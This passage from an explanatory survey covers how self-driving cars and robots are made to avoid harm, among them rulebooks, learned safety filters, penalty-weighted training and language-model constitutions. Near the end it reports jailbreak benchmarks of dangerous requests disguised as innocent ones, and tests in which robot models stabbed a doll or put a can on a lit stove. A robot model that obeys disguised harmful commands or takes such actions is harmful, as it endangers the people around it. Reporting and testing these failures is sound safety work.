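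A successor, *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), lets a planner switch between minimising risk as the car estimates it and minimising risk from other road users' perspectives. Their expectations matter because a driver who expects the car to brake, for example, faces more danger if it accelerates, even if the car predicts a safe gap. The estimates generally differed, and lowering the car's estimate may raise someone else's. The car drove more conservatively when other people would find its planned actions hard to predict. A fair formula isn't enough on its own, because sharing risk equally still leaves people in danger if the estimates are wrong.

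### Ranking the rules of the road

A weighted sum has to set how many speeding offences are as bad as one scrape. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) ranked the rules instead. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, and said they used the method on its cars, though their published examples are simplified.

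Each rule in a *rulebook* is a formula that measures how badly an outcome breaks the rule, with 0 for full compliance. Outcome A is at least as good as outcome B if, for every rule that A breaks more than B does, A breaks some higher-ranked rule less. When the rules are ranked in a single order from highest to lowest, this is the lexicographic ordering.

The formula used to score violations of a rule also affects how the car behaves. Censi and colleagues reject a speed rule that scores 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, because once a car had to speed briefly, slowing down again would not improve its score. They suggest counting the seconds spent above the limit, but with a limit of 45 km/h, this would rank 9 seconds at 90 km/h as better than 10 seconds at 46 km/h. Their other version multiplies the time by the excess speed, which gives a penalty of 405 for the first case and 10 for the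 second.

A rulebook may also leave some rules unranked. Suppose the car can stop behind an obstacle, squeeze past in its lane, or cross the line and leave more room. If getting past ranks above both lane-keeping and clearance, the car won't stop, but the rulebook doesn't determine which way it should pass. Someone still has to decide that before the car drives. A later designer can put clearance first in one country and lane-keeping first in another, without changing the rules the two countries share.

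Strict ranking can produce harsh results. In one example, the car must hit either an object in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle in the other. The rulebook ranks avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding any others, so the car hits the object. If the object were a pedestrian who had stepped into the road, the same two rules would make the car hit her rather than lightly scrape the oncoming vehicle. A rule about injury would have to rank above both to prevent this. Geisslinger and colleagues' discount is milder because they keep it below 100 per cent, so the car still gives some weight to a careless pedestrian's injury.

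*Lexicographic predictive control* applies such a ranking to the car's commands. The optimiser finds the smallest violation of the top rule, sets it as a limit, then minimises violation of the next rule within that limit, and so on. Wang and colleagues had already published an ethical controller for cars based on this principle in 2020. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) instead starts by looking for a plan that obeys every rule and, if there is none, relaxes the lowest-priority rules first. In a scenario with a parked car and two pedestrians, one of whom had just got out of the car, it relaxed the minimum-speed rule first.

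Because solving several problems in a row takes time, Hajieghrary and colleagues returned to a single weighted sum, with nine families of rules in four tiers covering safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency. Their optimiser took a median of 28 milliseconds per run. Four runs in a row would take 112 milliseconds, longer than the 100 milliseconds between plans. The slowest single run took 104 milliseconds, so even the faster design sometimes overran. The researchers call it a prototype that is neither formally safe nor guaranteed to finish in time.

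The weights of the four tiers differ by orders of magnitude, but they aren't a priority rule. Only the physical limits on speed, steering and acceleration are hard constraints. The rule against collisions is a soft constraint in the highest tier. The separate rule about keeping a proper distance from the vehicle in front is in the lowest tier, below comfort.

To save computing time, all the rules in a tier share one measure of violation at each step, set by the rule the plan breaks most. If the car can't avoid coming 1 metre too close to one pedestrian, coming just as close to a second pedestrian at the same moment adds nothing to the penalty. This shortcut therefore determines how the car combines the danger to two people, which the e-puck's designers never specified for their robot.

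Hajieghrary and colleagues tested the controller in 150 simulated scenarios based on recorded traffic. Across 16 safety and traffic rules, its compliance averaged 0.04 percentage points below that of the recorded human drivers. It did noticeably worse on some rules, including speed limits (2.3 points lower) and keeping off surfaces where a car shouldn't drive (2.9 points lower), mostly in the hardest scenarios. The car also scored about 10 points lower on two further rules because it didn't follow the human's path, but they argue that these rules measure imitation instead of good driving. Like the NAO's recorder, the controller logs how far it broke each rule in every cycle, so an engineer can check which rules it broke and by how much.

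### Hidden prices on people

Any weight on risk implies a trade-off between injury and other goals, such as saving time. Suppose a planner gives each minute of delay a penalty of 1 and multiplies risk by 10,000. It will accept up to an extra one-in-10,000 chance of the worst possible injury to save a minute. It therefore treats that injury as equal to 10,000 minutes, or about a week, of travel time, even though no programmer explicitly set that value.

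If avoiding harm took absolute priority, the car could not trade safety for other goals, but it would never drive, because driving always carries some risk. Setting a maximum acceptable risk lets it drive, but also lets it accept any risk below that maximum for a large enough benefit. Geisslinger and colleagues reply that roads already involve this trade-off, because a speed limit implicitly weighs people's safety against the flow of traffic. They want society to debate how much risk it will accept for mobility. Gerdes and Thornton likewise think that explicit costs and constraints let programmers, regulators and road users discuss the priorities openly.

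This is a good reply for the maximum acceptable risk, which is one number with a plain meaning, but it is less convincing for the weights. A pedestrian who knows that w_E equals 1 still can't predict how closely a car will pass her, because that also depends on the weights for comfort and travel time. Developers would have to publish the resulting trade-offs, such as how many seconds the car will add to its trip to halve her risk.

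*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a way to examine those trade-offs without replacing the planner. It identifies the people a manoeuvre affects, lists their reasons and scores how well the planned path fits those reasons. In its example, a car follows a slow cyclist on a road with double yellow lines. The scores depend on judgements about whose reasons matter, but the people affected can recognise a reason more easily than a coefficient in a cost function.

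Penalties based on expected injury can also change how people behave. Gerdes and Thornton discuss an example from the engineer Noah Goodall, in which a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists chooses the one wearing a helmet because he is more likely to survive. This would give riders a reason not to wear helmets. The same calculation would direct collisions towards people who had paid for safer cars. Gerdes and Thornton instead propose ranking collisions by the kind of road user, without estimating injuries. They add that sensors often couldn't supply the details needed for such estimates, though this argument weakens as sensors improve.

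Geisslinger and colleagues exclude age and gender from their harm model but include mass. If a collision with one of two vehicles is unavoidable and everything else is equal, their model predicts less harm to the people in the heavier one, so somebody who bought a heavy car for protection could become the preferred target. They also assign motorised road users a small responsibility that grows with their vehicle's mass, because heavy vehicles endanger others. Some people will think that fair, but it is a policy on car buying, which voters may not expect steering software to contain.

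Geisslinger and colleagues leave the final weights to social consensus and further research, but they also call user choice an important requirement. These aims conflict when one person's setting changes another person's risk. The researchers cite evidence that passengers have an incentive to ride in cars that protect them regardless of the harm to others, so letting them choose the weights freely could bring back the selfish planner. Passengers could safely choose how gently the car brakes for a red light, but they shouldn't be able to lower the weight on a cyclist's risk.

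## Robots that learn their predictions or their penalties

Suppose a robot arm has to lift an open bag of sweets off a table. Programmers would struggle to write a simulator for this because they would need equations for how the bag folds and the sweets slide inside it. But anyone can tell from a photograph whether the sweets have spilled. A robot can learn from such photographs what its movements lead to and which results count as failures.

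A robot that learns its predictions can avoid harms that the Bristol group's hand-written simulations couldn't represent, but its prediction errors are harder to bound. The e-puck's programmers could list what their simulator left out, such as people who step aside, but nobody can produce such a list by inspecting a network with millions of parameters.

### Learning what a spill looks like

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, worked on this task with a Franka Research 3 arm and an open bag of Skittles. They recorded 1,300 attempts at handling the bag. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, picked the bag up cleanly in 150 and spilled sweets in the other 150.

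They used the recordings to train a *learned world model*, a predictor of future states that is learned from data instead of written by a programmer. The model compresses the camera images into a large set of numbers called a *latent state*. It predicts the next latent state from the last three latent states and the arm's movements.

The researchers then labelled by hand the images that showed a spill. From these labels, a small network learned to give each latent state a margin, which is positive if the state resembles the safe images and negative if it resembles a spill. The rule therefore depends on what the researchers counted as a spill. It concerns physical safety rather than ethics, although someone could instead label images that show a moral wrong, such as a robot blocking a wheelchair user's way.

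### When a spill becomes unavoidable

Once an image shows sweets on the table, it is too late to act. Nakamura and colleagues therefore give each latent state z a safety value V, using a method from control theory called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability:

V(z) = the smaller of (the margin of z) and (the highest V that any action can reach next)

A state's value is then the lowest safety margin on the best path that starts there. Suppose the arm is holding the bag by its closed end and nothing has spilled, so the current margin is 0.8. Lowering the bag leads to a state with a value of 0.7, and pulling it up sharply leads to one with a value of −0.5. Lowering the bag is the better action, and because 0.7 is less than the current margin of 0.8, the present state has a value of 0.7.

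If the arm pulls the bag up anyway, the next image may still show no spill, with a margin of 0.6. But if every action now leads to sweets on the table, and the best of them has a value of −0.5, the state's value is also −0.5, because the spill is unavoidable even though it isn't visible yet. In a simulated task where an arm had to lift a block from between two others, the value turned negative at step 14, when the outer blocks began to tip, and the margin turned negative only at step 28, when they had fallen.

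Latent states contain too many numbers for V to be calculated exactly, so another network learns to approximate it by practising inside the world model, where spills do no damage.

While the arm works, its ordinary controller, the *task policy*, proposes an action. The world model predicts the next latent state, and the filter lets the action through if that state's value is above 0.3. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the safest action according to a separate safety policy. In theory the threshold could be 0, but the researchers left a margin for errors and delays. In the example, the arm could lower the bag but not pull it up.

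The filter works like a hard constraint on the predicted value, but it still supplies an action when every option looks bad. It is also fast because the arm predicts only one step of one action, 15 times a second, and relies on the learned value to summarise the long-term consequences. The e-puck's engine, by comparison, simulated 10 seconds for each of 30 actions.

### A filter compared with a penalty

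Nakamura and colleagues used the block-lifting task to compare their filter directly with penalties. They trained a task policy whose reward included a penalty for knocking over the outer blocks, trying several weights to find a good one. They then added either their own filter or an older kind, which estimates the risk of failure and intervenes when that risk exceeds a chosen limit. Each version made 50 attempts in simulation.

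| Controller | Lifted the block safely | Knocked a block over | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Penalty and a risk limit of 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Penalty and a risk limit of 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Penalty and the latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

With the penalty alone, the robot learned to lift the block even when that would topple another, as expected from a weighted sum. Halving the risk limit made the arm give up on most attempts and prevented only three more accidents. The new filter's advantage over the looser risk limit (10 accidents against 14) is less certain, because the difference could easily be due to chance.

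### Fifteen bags of Skittles

Nakamura and colleagues wanted a task policy for the physical arm that would reliably spill sweets, so they trained one on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end after secretly sealing the opening. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. Three of the four spills with the filter were a single Skittle each. If the filter had no effect, a difference this large would occur about 3 times in 100.

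A second policy, which had learned to grasp the bag properly, spilled one Skittle in total without the filter and one with it, so the filter didn't add spills when the policy was already good. The filter also worked when a human operated the robot, blocking a sharp upward pull but only slowing a side-to-side movement.

These trials counted spills but not completed lifts, and a robot can avoid spilling by never lifting the bag. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) reports a follow-up on the same task that counted spills and completed lifts separately, with 20 trials from each of three starting positions. The unfiltered policy spilled every time. A smoother filter, which adjusts the proposed action instead of replacing it, could guide the arm to a safe lift. But from one starting position, it sometimes pushed the arm into situations outside the task policy's training,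 and the arm completed fewer lifts.

Nakamura and colleagues also tried bags that the model had not seen. The filter prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags, and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with Classic and Peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the model recognised the M&M's bags as similar but predicted their movements as if they were Skittles bags. If so, the error was in the prediction rather than the rule, and such errors are hard to notice in advance because the image looks familiar.

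### What the world model leaves out

A learned filter can protect only against outcomes that its world model can predict, so somebody has to record failures for it to learn from. Failures involving sweets are easy to record, but nobody would let robots repeatedly knock over people on crutches to collect data. A filter for that harm would have to learn from dummies, simulations or accident footage, all of which differ from a robot knocking over a real person.

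Missing training examples can also make a filter too cautious. In another simulation, Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model for a small car using only recordings in which the car drove straight or turned left. The filter classified states as unsafe when the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right, because the model had never learned that the car could turn right.

Some harms don't show up in ordinary camera images. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a test in which a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax burned. A filter that used an ordinary camera failed in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also used an infrared camera lifted the pan every time. More training images from the ordinary camera might not have helped much, since they don't show temperature directly.

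*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes the general problem. If the compression discards the detail that separates a safe state from an unsafe one, both get the same latent state and the filter has to treat them alike, so it will either stop the robot needlessly or let it fail. A proof about the latent state also doesn't automatically hold for the physical robot, just as the proofs about the NAO's decisions didn't cover its cameras.

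*When World Models Lie* (2026) shows that several world models can agree on a wrong prediction, so checking for disagreement between them can miss errors. This seems likely if all the models have seen only Skittles bags. The paper proposes comparing each prediction with what the camera shows a moment later. The filter then widens the range of states it considers possible and uses the lowest value in that range. If a predicted value of 0.5 could be as low as 0.2, a filter with a threshold of 0.3 would intervene. This helps only if the model's errors become visible before the spill is unavoidable. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) instead trains the filter to withstand prediction errors, whose likely size it estimates from 200 recordings kept out of training. Its camera-based manipulation tests were in simulation.

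Changing the rule normally means training the value network again. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids this by letting the user specify the rule with an image while the robot is running. A physical Franka arm swept small objects across a table with a brush, and the image showed an arrangement that the arm had to avoid.

### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

A robot can also learn to avoid harm during training, without a filter that checks its actions afterwards. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *SafeVLA* with a *vision-language-action model*, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the robot's actions. The robot's tasks were to find an object in a house, pick one up, or do both.

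They defined five kinds of unsafe event:

- getting stuck or colliding repeatedly in a tight corner
- hitting something that the robot saw earlier but can't see now
- damaging fragile things near the target object
- knocking over something precarious, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove

Each event has a cost of 1. All five are matters of ordinary physical safety, and they enter as a limit on the average total cost per run. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward R whose expected cost C is no more than a limit b. The usual way to solve such a problem is to combine the two in a *Lagrangian*:

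L = −R + λ(C − b), with λ ≥ 0

Training adjusts the policy to make L smaller and adjusts λ, the *multiplier*, to make L larger. (The formula that Zhang and colleagues print for L omits b, but their rule for updating λ includes it.) For any fixed λ, the policy is simply maximising reward minus λ times cost, so λ is a penalty weight. After each round of training, it changes according to the rule:

new λ = old λ + α(C − b)

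Here α sets the step size, and λ never goes below zero. Zhang and colleagues started λ at 0.001 and set α to 0.035. They set b at 20 per cent of the cost the robot incurred after learning the task with no safety limit. For finding an object, that cost was 11.60, so b was 2.32.

Suppose the robot starts with a cost of 11.60, which is 9.28 over the limit of 2.32. The first update adds 0.035 × 9.28 = 0.325 to λ, raising it from 0.001 to 0.326. The higher penalty favors safer behavior, so the cost might then fall to 8.32. That is still 6 over the limit, so the second update adds 0.035 × 6 = 0.21, and λ rises to 0.536. Before the first update, a reward of just over 0.001 was enough to outweigh the penalty for an unsafe event. After the second, the reward must be more than 0.536. Once the cost drops below the limit, λ starts to fall.

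This is the same kind of multiplier that set the critical weight for the double yellow line, but here training finds it by trial and error, so designers don't have to guess a fixed weight as they usually do for predictive controllers. In the simulations, the adjustable weight led to more completed tasks than any fixed weight that met the same limit.

The designers still have to choose b, which limits only the average number of unsafe events per run. A robot with a limit of 2.32 could complete nine runs with no unsafe events and have 23 in the tenth. Because every event counts as 1, it could also knock a knife off a table to avoid bumping a door frame twice. Zhang and colleagues counted events equally for simplicity, and say that weighting them by severity would be crucial for real use.

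### SafeVLA in simulation and on a physical robot

All published figures for SafeVLA come from simulated houses. The table compares SafeVLA with the same starting model trained only to complete the tasks.

| Task | Success, task training only | Success, with the limit | Unsafe events per run, task training only | Unsafe events per run, with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
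| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and fetch an object | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Zhang and colleagues report an 83.58 per cent reduction in total cost across the three tasks. This is a large improvement, but most households would not keep a robot that had eight unsafe events each time it fetched something.

The limit also helped when the robot's instructions were almost impossible to carry out. The robot without a limit kept moving around clumsily and averaged 72 unsafe events per run, while the one with a limit averaged 2.2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety had become largely independent of success. They also found a weak link between the two (p = 0.014), but dismissed it because they had set their significance threshold at 0.01.

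The training scenes mattered as much as the mathematics, because a robot can't learn from a penalty to avoid a hazard that it never meets. When the researchers trained the robot under the same limit in simple one-room scenes without the specially chosen hazards, it later averaged 5.0 unsafe events instead of 1.9 and found the object in only 64.5 per cent of runs.

Zhang and colleagues tested a trained policy on a physical two-armed robot by having it pick up an object. They report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, and they published videos but no success rate or count of unsafe events. Separate software converted the camera images into object positions for the policy. The test therefore shows that the learned behaviour can transfer to a real arm with the help of this software, but gives little evidence of how often it does.

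Later systems try to improve on this kind of training. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a learned video world model to predict safety costs during training, so the robot learns both its predictions and its response to the penalty from data. *ShieldVLA* (2026) criticises soft penalties for leaving some violations in place or making the robot too cautious. It borrows the reachability idea from the Skittles filter and trains the robot to pursue its task when it can still stay safe and to recover when it is close to failure. On five benchmarks, its safety cost averaged 57 per cent lower than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher.

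*VLSA* (2025) raises the more basic objection that once training ends, λ is no longer part of the controller and nothing checks whether the next movement is safe. The policy is only likely to behave well, so *VLSA* adds a layer of explicit constraints that operates while the robot moves.

### From "not above the laptop" to a boundary in the air

In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already built such a layer for rules that people consider common sense. For instance, a robot should not carry a cup of water over a laptop, but a collision detector would not flag this because the space above the laptop is empty. The robot could safely carry a dry sponge along the same path.

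The system first builds a three-dimensional map of the scene from camera images and labels the objects in it. It then queries GPT-4o, a language model, about the object in the robot's grip and each object nearby. For the cup and the laptop, GPT-4o returns "above" as a forbidden position, "caution" near the laptop, and "constrained rotation" for the cup.

Next, the system turns "above" into geometry. It fits a smooth shape round the laptop and stretches it upwards beyond the robot's reach. A function h is positive outside this shape, zero on its surface and negative inside. The robot must then satisfy a condition known as a *control barrier*:

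rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a function that sets how quickly the arm may approach the boundary. In one demonstration, it was h² normally and h²/4 when the robot had to be cautious. When h is 0.4, the arm may reduce h by at most 0.16 a second, or 0.04 with caution. At the boundary, h is 0 and the arm may not reduce it at all, so an arm that starts outside the forbidden region stays outside. The filter runs 45 times a second, each time calculating the permitted movement closest to the operator's or task policy's command.

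The rules about position and caution are hard constraints. Brunke and colleagues made the rule about tilting a soft one because a hard constraint might have left the robot with no permitted movement. This is a little awkward, since tilting a cup is the most obvious way to spill it. In their test, the rule reduced the median rotation speed by 75 per cent compared with carrying the sponge.

They tested the filter on a physical Franka arm, using 40 recorded movements by human operators. With a cup of water near some books, the arm broke at least one rule 70 per cent of the time without a filter, and 65 per cent of the time with a filter that only prevented collisions and similar physical faults. With the full filter, it broke no rules in any of the 40 movements. In a small user study, operators completed 132 tasks an hour with the filter, compared with 120 without it.

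The zero shows only that the arm obeyed the constraints it was given. Brunke and colleagues checked separately whether the language model had chosen the right ones, using more than 50 constraints written in advance. The model found 99 per cent of them, but only 60 per cent of the constraints it proposed were correct. For 50 genuine constraints, it would add about 33 unnecessary ones. This is better than missing constraints, because an unnecessary one usually just makes the arm take a detour, while a missing one could let it ruin a laptop. However, the researchers adjusted their questions until the model's answers on this set were good enough, so it may be less accurate in a new kitchen.

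These are also rules of physical safety. The scenes were static except for what the robot moved. If a person reached for the laptop, the map would change while the arm was using it.

### Constitutions for robots

In 2009, roboticists said they couldn't build Asimov's laws into a robot because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) quotes this remark and argues that language models have changed the situation, since a robot can now receive its rules as text.

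Google DeepMind wrote rules by hand for a language model that chose tasks for its robots. According to OODA Loop's *Google wrote a ‘Robot Constitution’* (2024), the rules prohibited tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. Over seven months, 53 robots in four office buildings carried out more than 77,000 trials, some under remote control. As further safeguards, the robots stopped if the force on their joints exceeded a limit, and people could switch them off with a physical button.

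A rule against all sharp objects is easy to follow but makes a robot useless in a kitchen. Sermanet and colleagues therefore generated more specific rules from examples. They started with ordinary images of homes and offices. One model proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and another edited the image to match. The first model then wrote both harmless and harmful instructions for the new scene, along with rules that would prevent the harmful ones. The researchers also drew on hospital reports of injuries.

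They call the resulting list of rules a *constitution*. It goes at the start of the model's input, and the model then outputs whether an instruction violates it. The constitution therefore filters instructions without using weights or a formula. In one example, a robot cook is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model's output classifies this instruction as a violation, cites the rule about fire hazards, and suggests turning the stove off first.

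The same process produced the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given scene. Most concern physical safety, such as whether to leave a freshly mopped school corridor without warning signs. A smaller share are clearly ethical dilemmas, such as whether a superintelligent machine ordered to make as many paper clips as possible should take over the world economy to do it.

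With the best constitution, the model's answers agreed with people's judgements 84.3 per cent of the time, more often than with human-written constitutions or no constitution. An automatic process for revising rules raised one constitution's score from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. The test is less thorough than the benchmark's nearly 3 million instructions suggest, because almost all of them are unlabelled training data and people labelled only 1,140.

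Rules in English are easier to read and change than penalty weights. A hospital could add a rule about patients' privacy without retraining. But the same rule can lead to different answers when the scene or the request changes slightly, and there is no formula for predicting when that will happen.

### Judging a scene and acting in it

A robot can answer every question about a scene correctly and still cause harm. A model would be right to approve the instruction "Put the cup on the shelf," but if the arm then carries the cup over a laptop, the harm comes from the path, which the model was not asked about. Brunke and colleagues' filter would prevent this. But it might not stop the robot from following an instruction to hand a toddler a cup of boiling water, because it has no rule about who receives an object.

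Google DeepMind's later benchmarks come closer to testing a robot's actions. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which added videos of scenes that lead to injury and tests of whether a model respects a robot's physical limits. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues give the example of a box that may be too heavy to lift in *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*. Google DeepMind (2026) announced ASIMOV-Agentic in July. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, the benchmark tests whether the model that plans a robot's behaviour refuses unsafe commands, reports impossible tasks and asks a person for help.

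In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that rule-following and yes-or-no judgements do not adequately test whether a model makes safe decisions. Their benchmark has 1,092 tasks based on a single moment and 540 that follow a longer sequence. Sequences matter because each step can look harmless even when the last one causes harm.

Among the newest results on robots in motion, Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the company's model halted a humanoid robot when a person was near and restarted it only once the area was clear. This is an ordinary safety stop like those long used in factories, except that a learned model detects the person.

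In November 2026, the company presented a successor, Gemini Robotics 2.5, which checks the robot's reasoning for hazards as it works. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), the share of tasks that robots completed safely rose by 33 per cent near obstacles and 43 per cent near people. These increases are hard to interpret without the starting figures, because a 43 per cent rise could take the share from 20 to 29 per cent or from 60 to 86. The robots also sorted car parts in two Mercedes-Benz factories with 96 per cent success, but that figure measures success at the task, not safety.

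The company also released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a benchmark of dangerous requests disguised as innocent ones. Infobae reports that the latest system resisted 99.5 per cent of them, compared with 82 per cent for the earlier model. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, citing Ars Technica, gives 98.8 and 73.5 per cent. It also says the benchmark has 1,500 requests, of which 18 would succeed at the 98.8 per cent rate. Neither report explains the difference, and all the figures come from the company, with no outside check.

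Another company, Robocurve, tested how robots responded to dangerous instructions. In one test, described in Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*, a baby doll lay next to a baguette and the robot was told to stab the object that wasn't the bread. Robots exceeded the accepted level of risk in 27 per cent of the tests. Mehr News Agency's *روبات جدید گوگل آسیب نرساندن به کودکان را میآموزد* adds that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to stab the doll, but put a can on a lit stove and a tool in a toaster. The reports don't give the number of tests or define the accepted level of risk. Robocurve ran its tests before Gemini Robotics 2.5 came out, so its results don't contradict Google's figures for that system.

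When the testers blurred the camera images, the failure rate rose from 27 to 88 per cent. Blurring does not change the robot's rules, so most of those failures must have happened because the blurred images lacked information the model needed. A much simpler rule, which stops the robot whenever its camera image is too blurred to use, might have prevented many of them.
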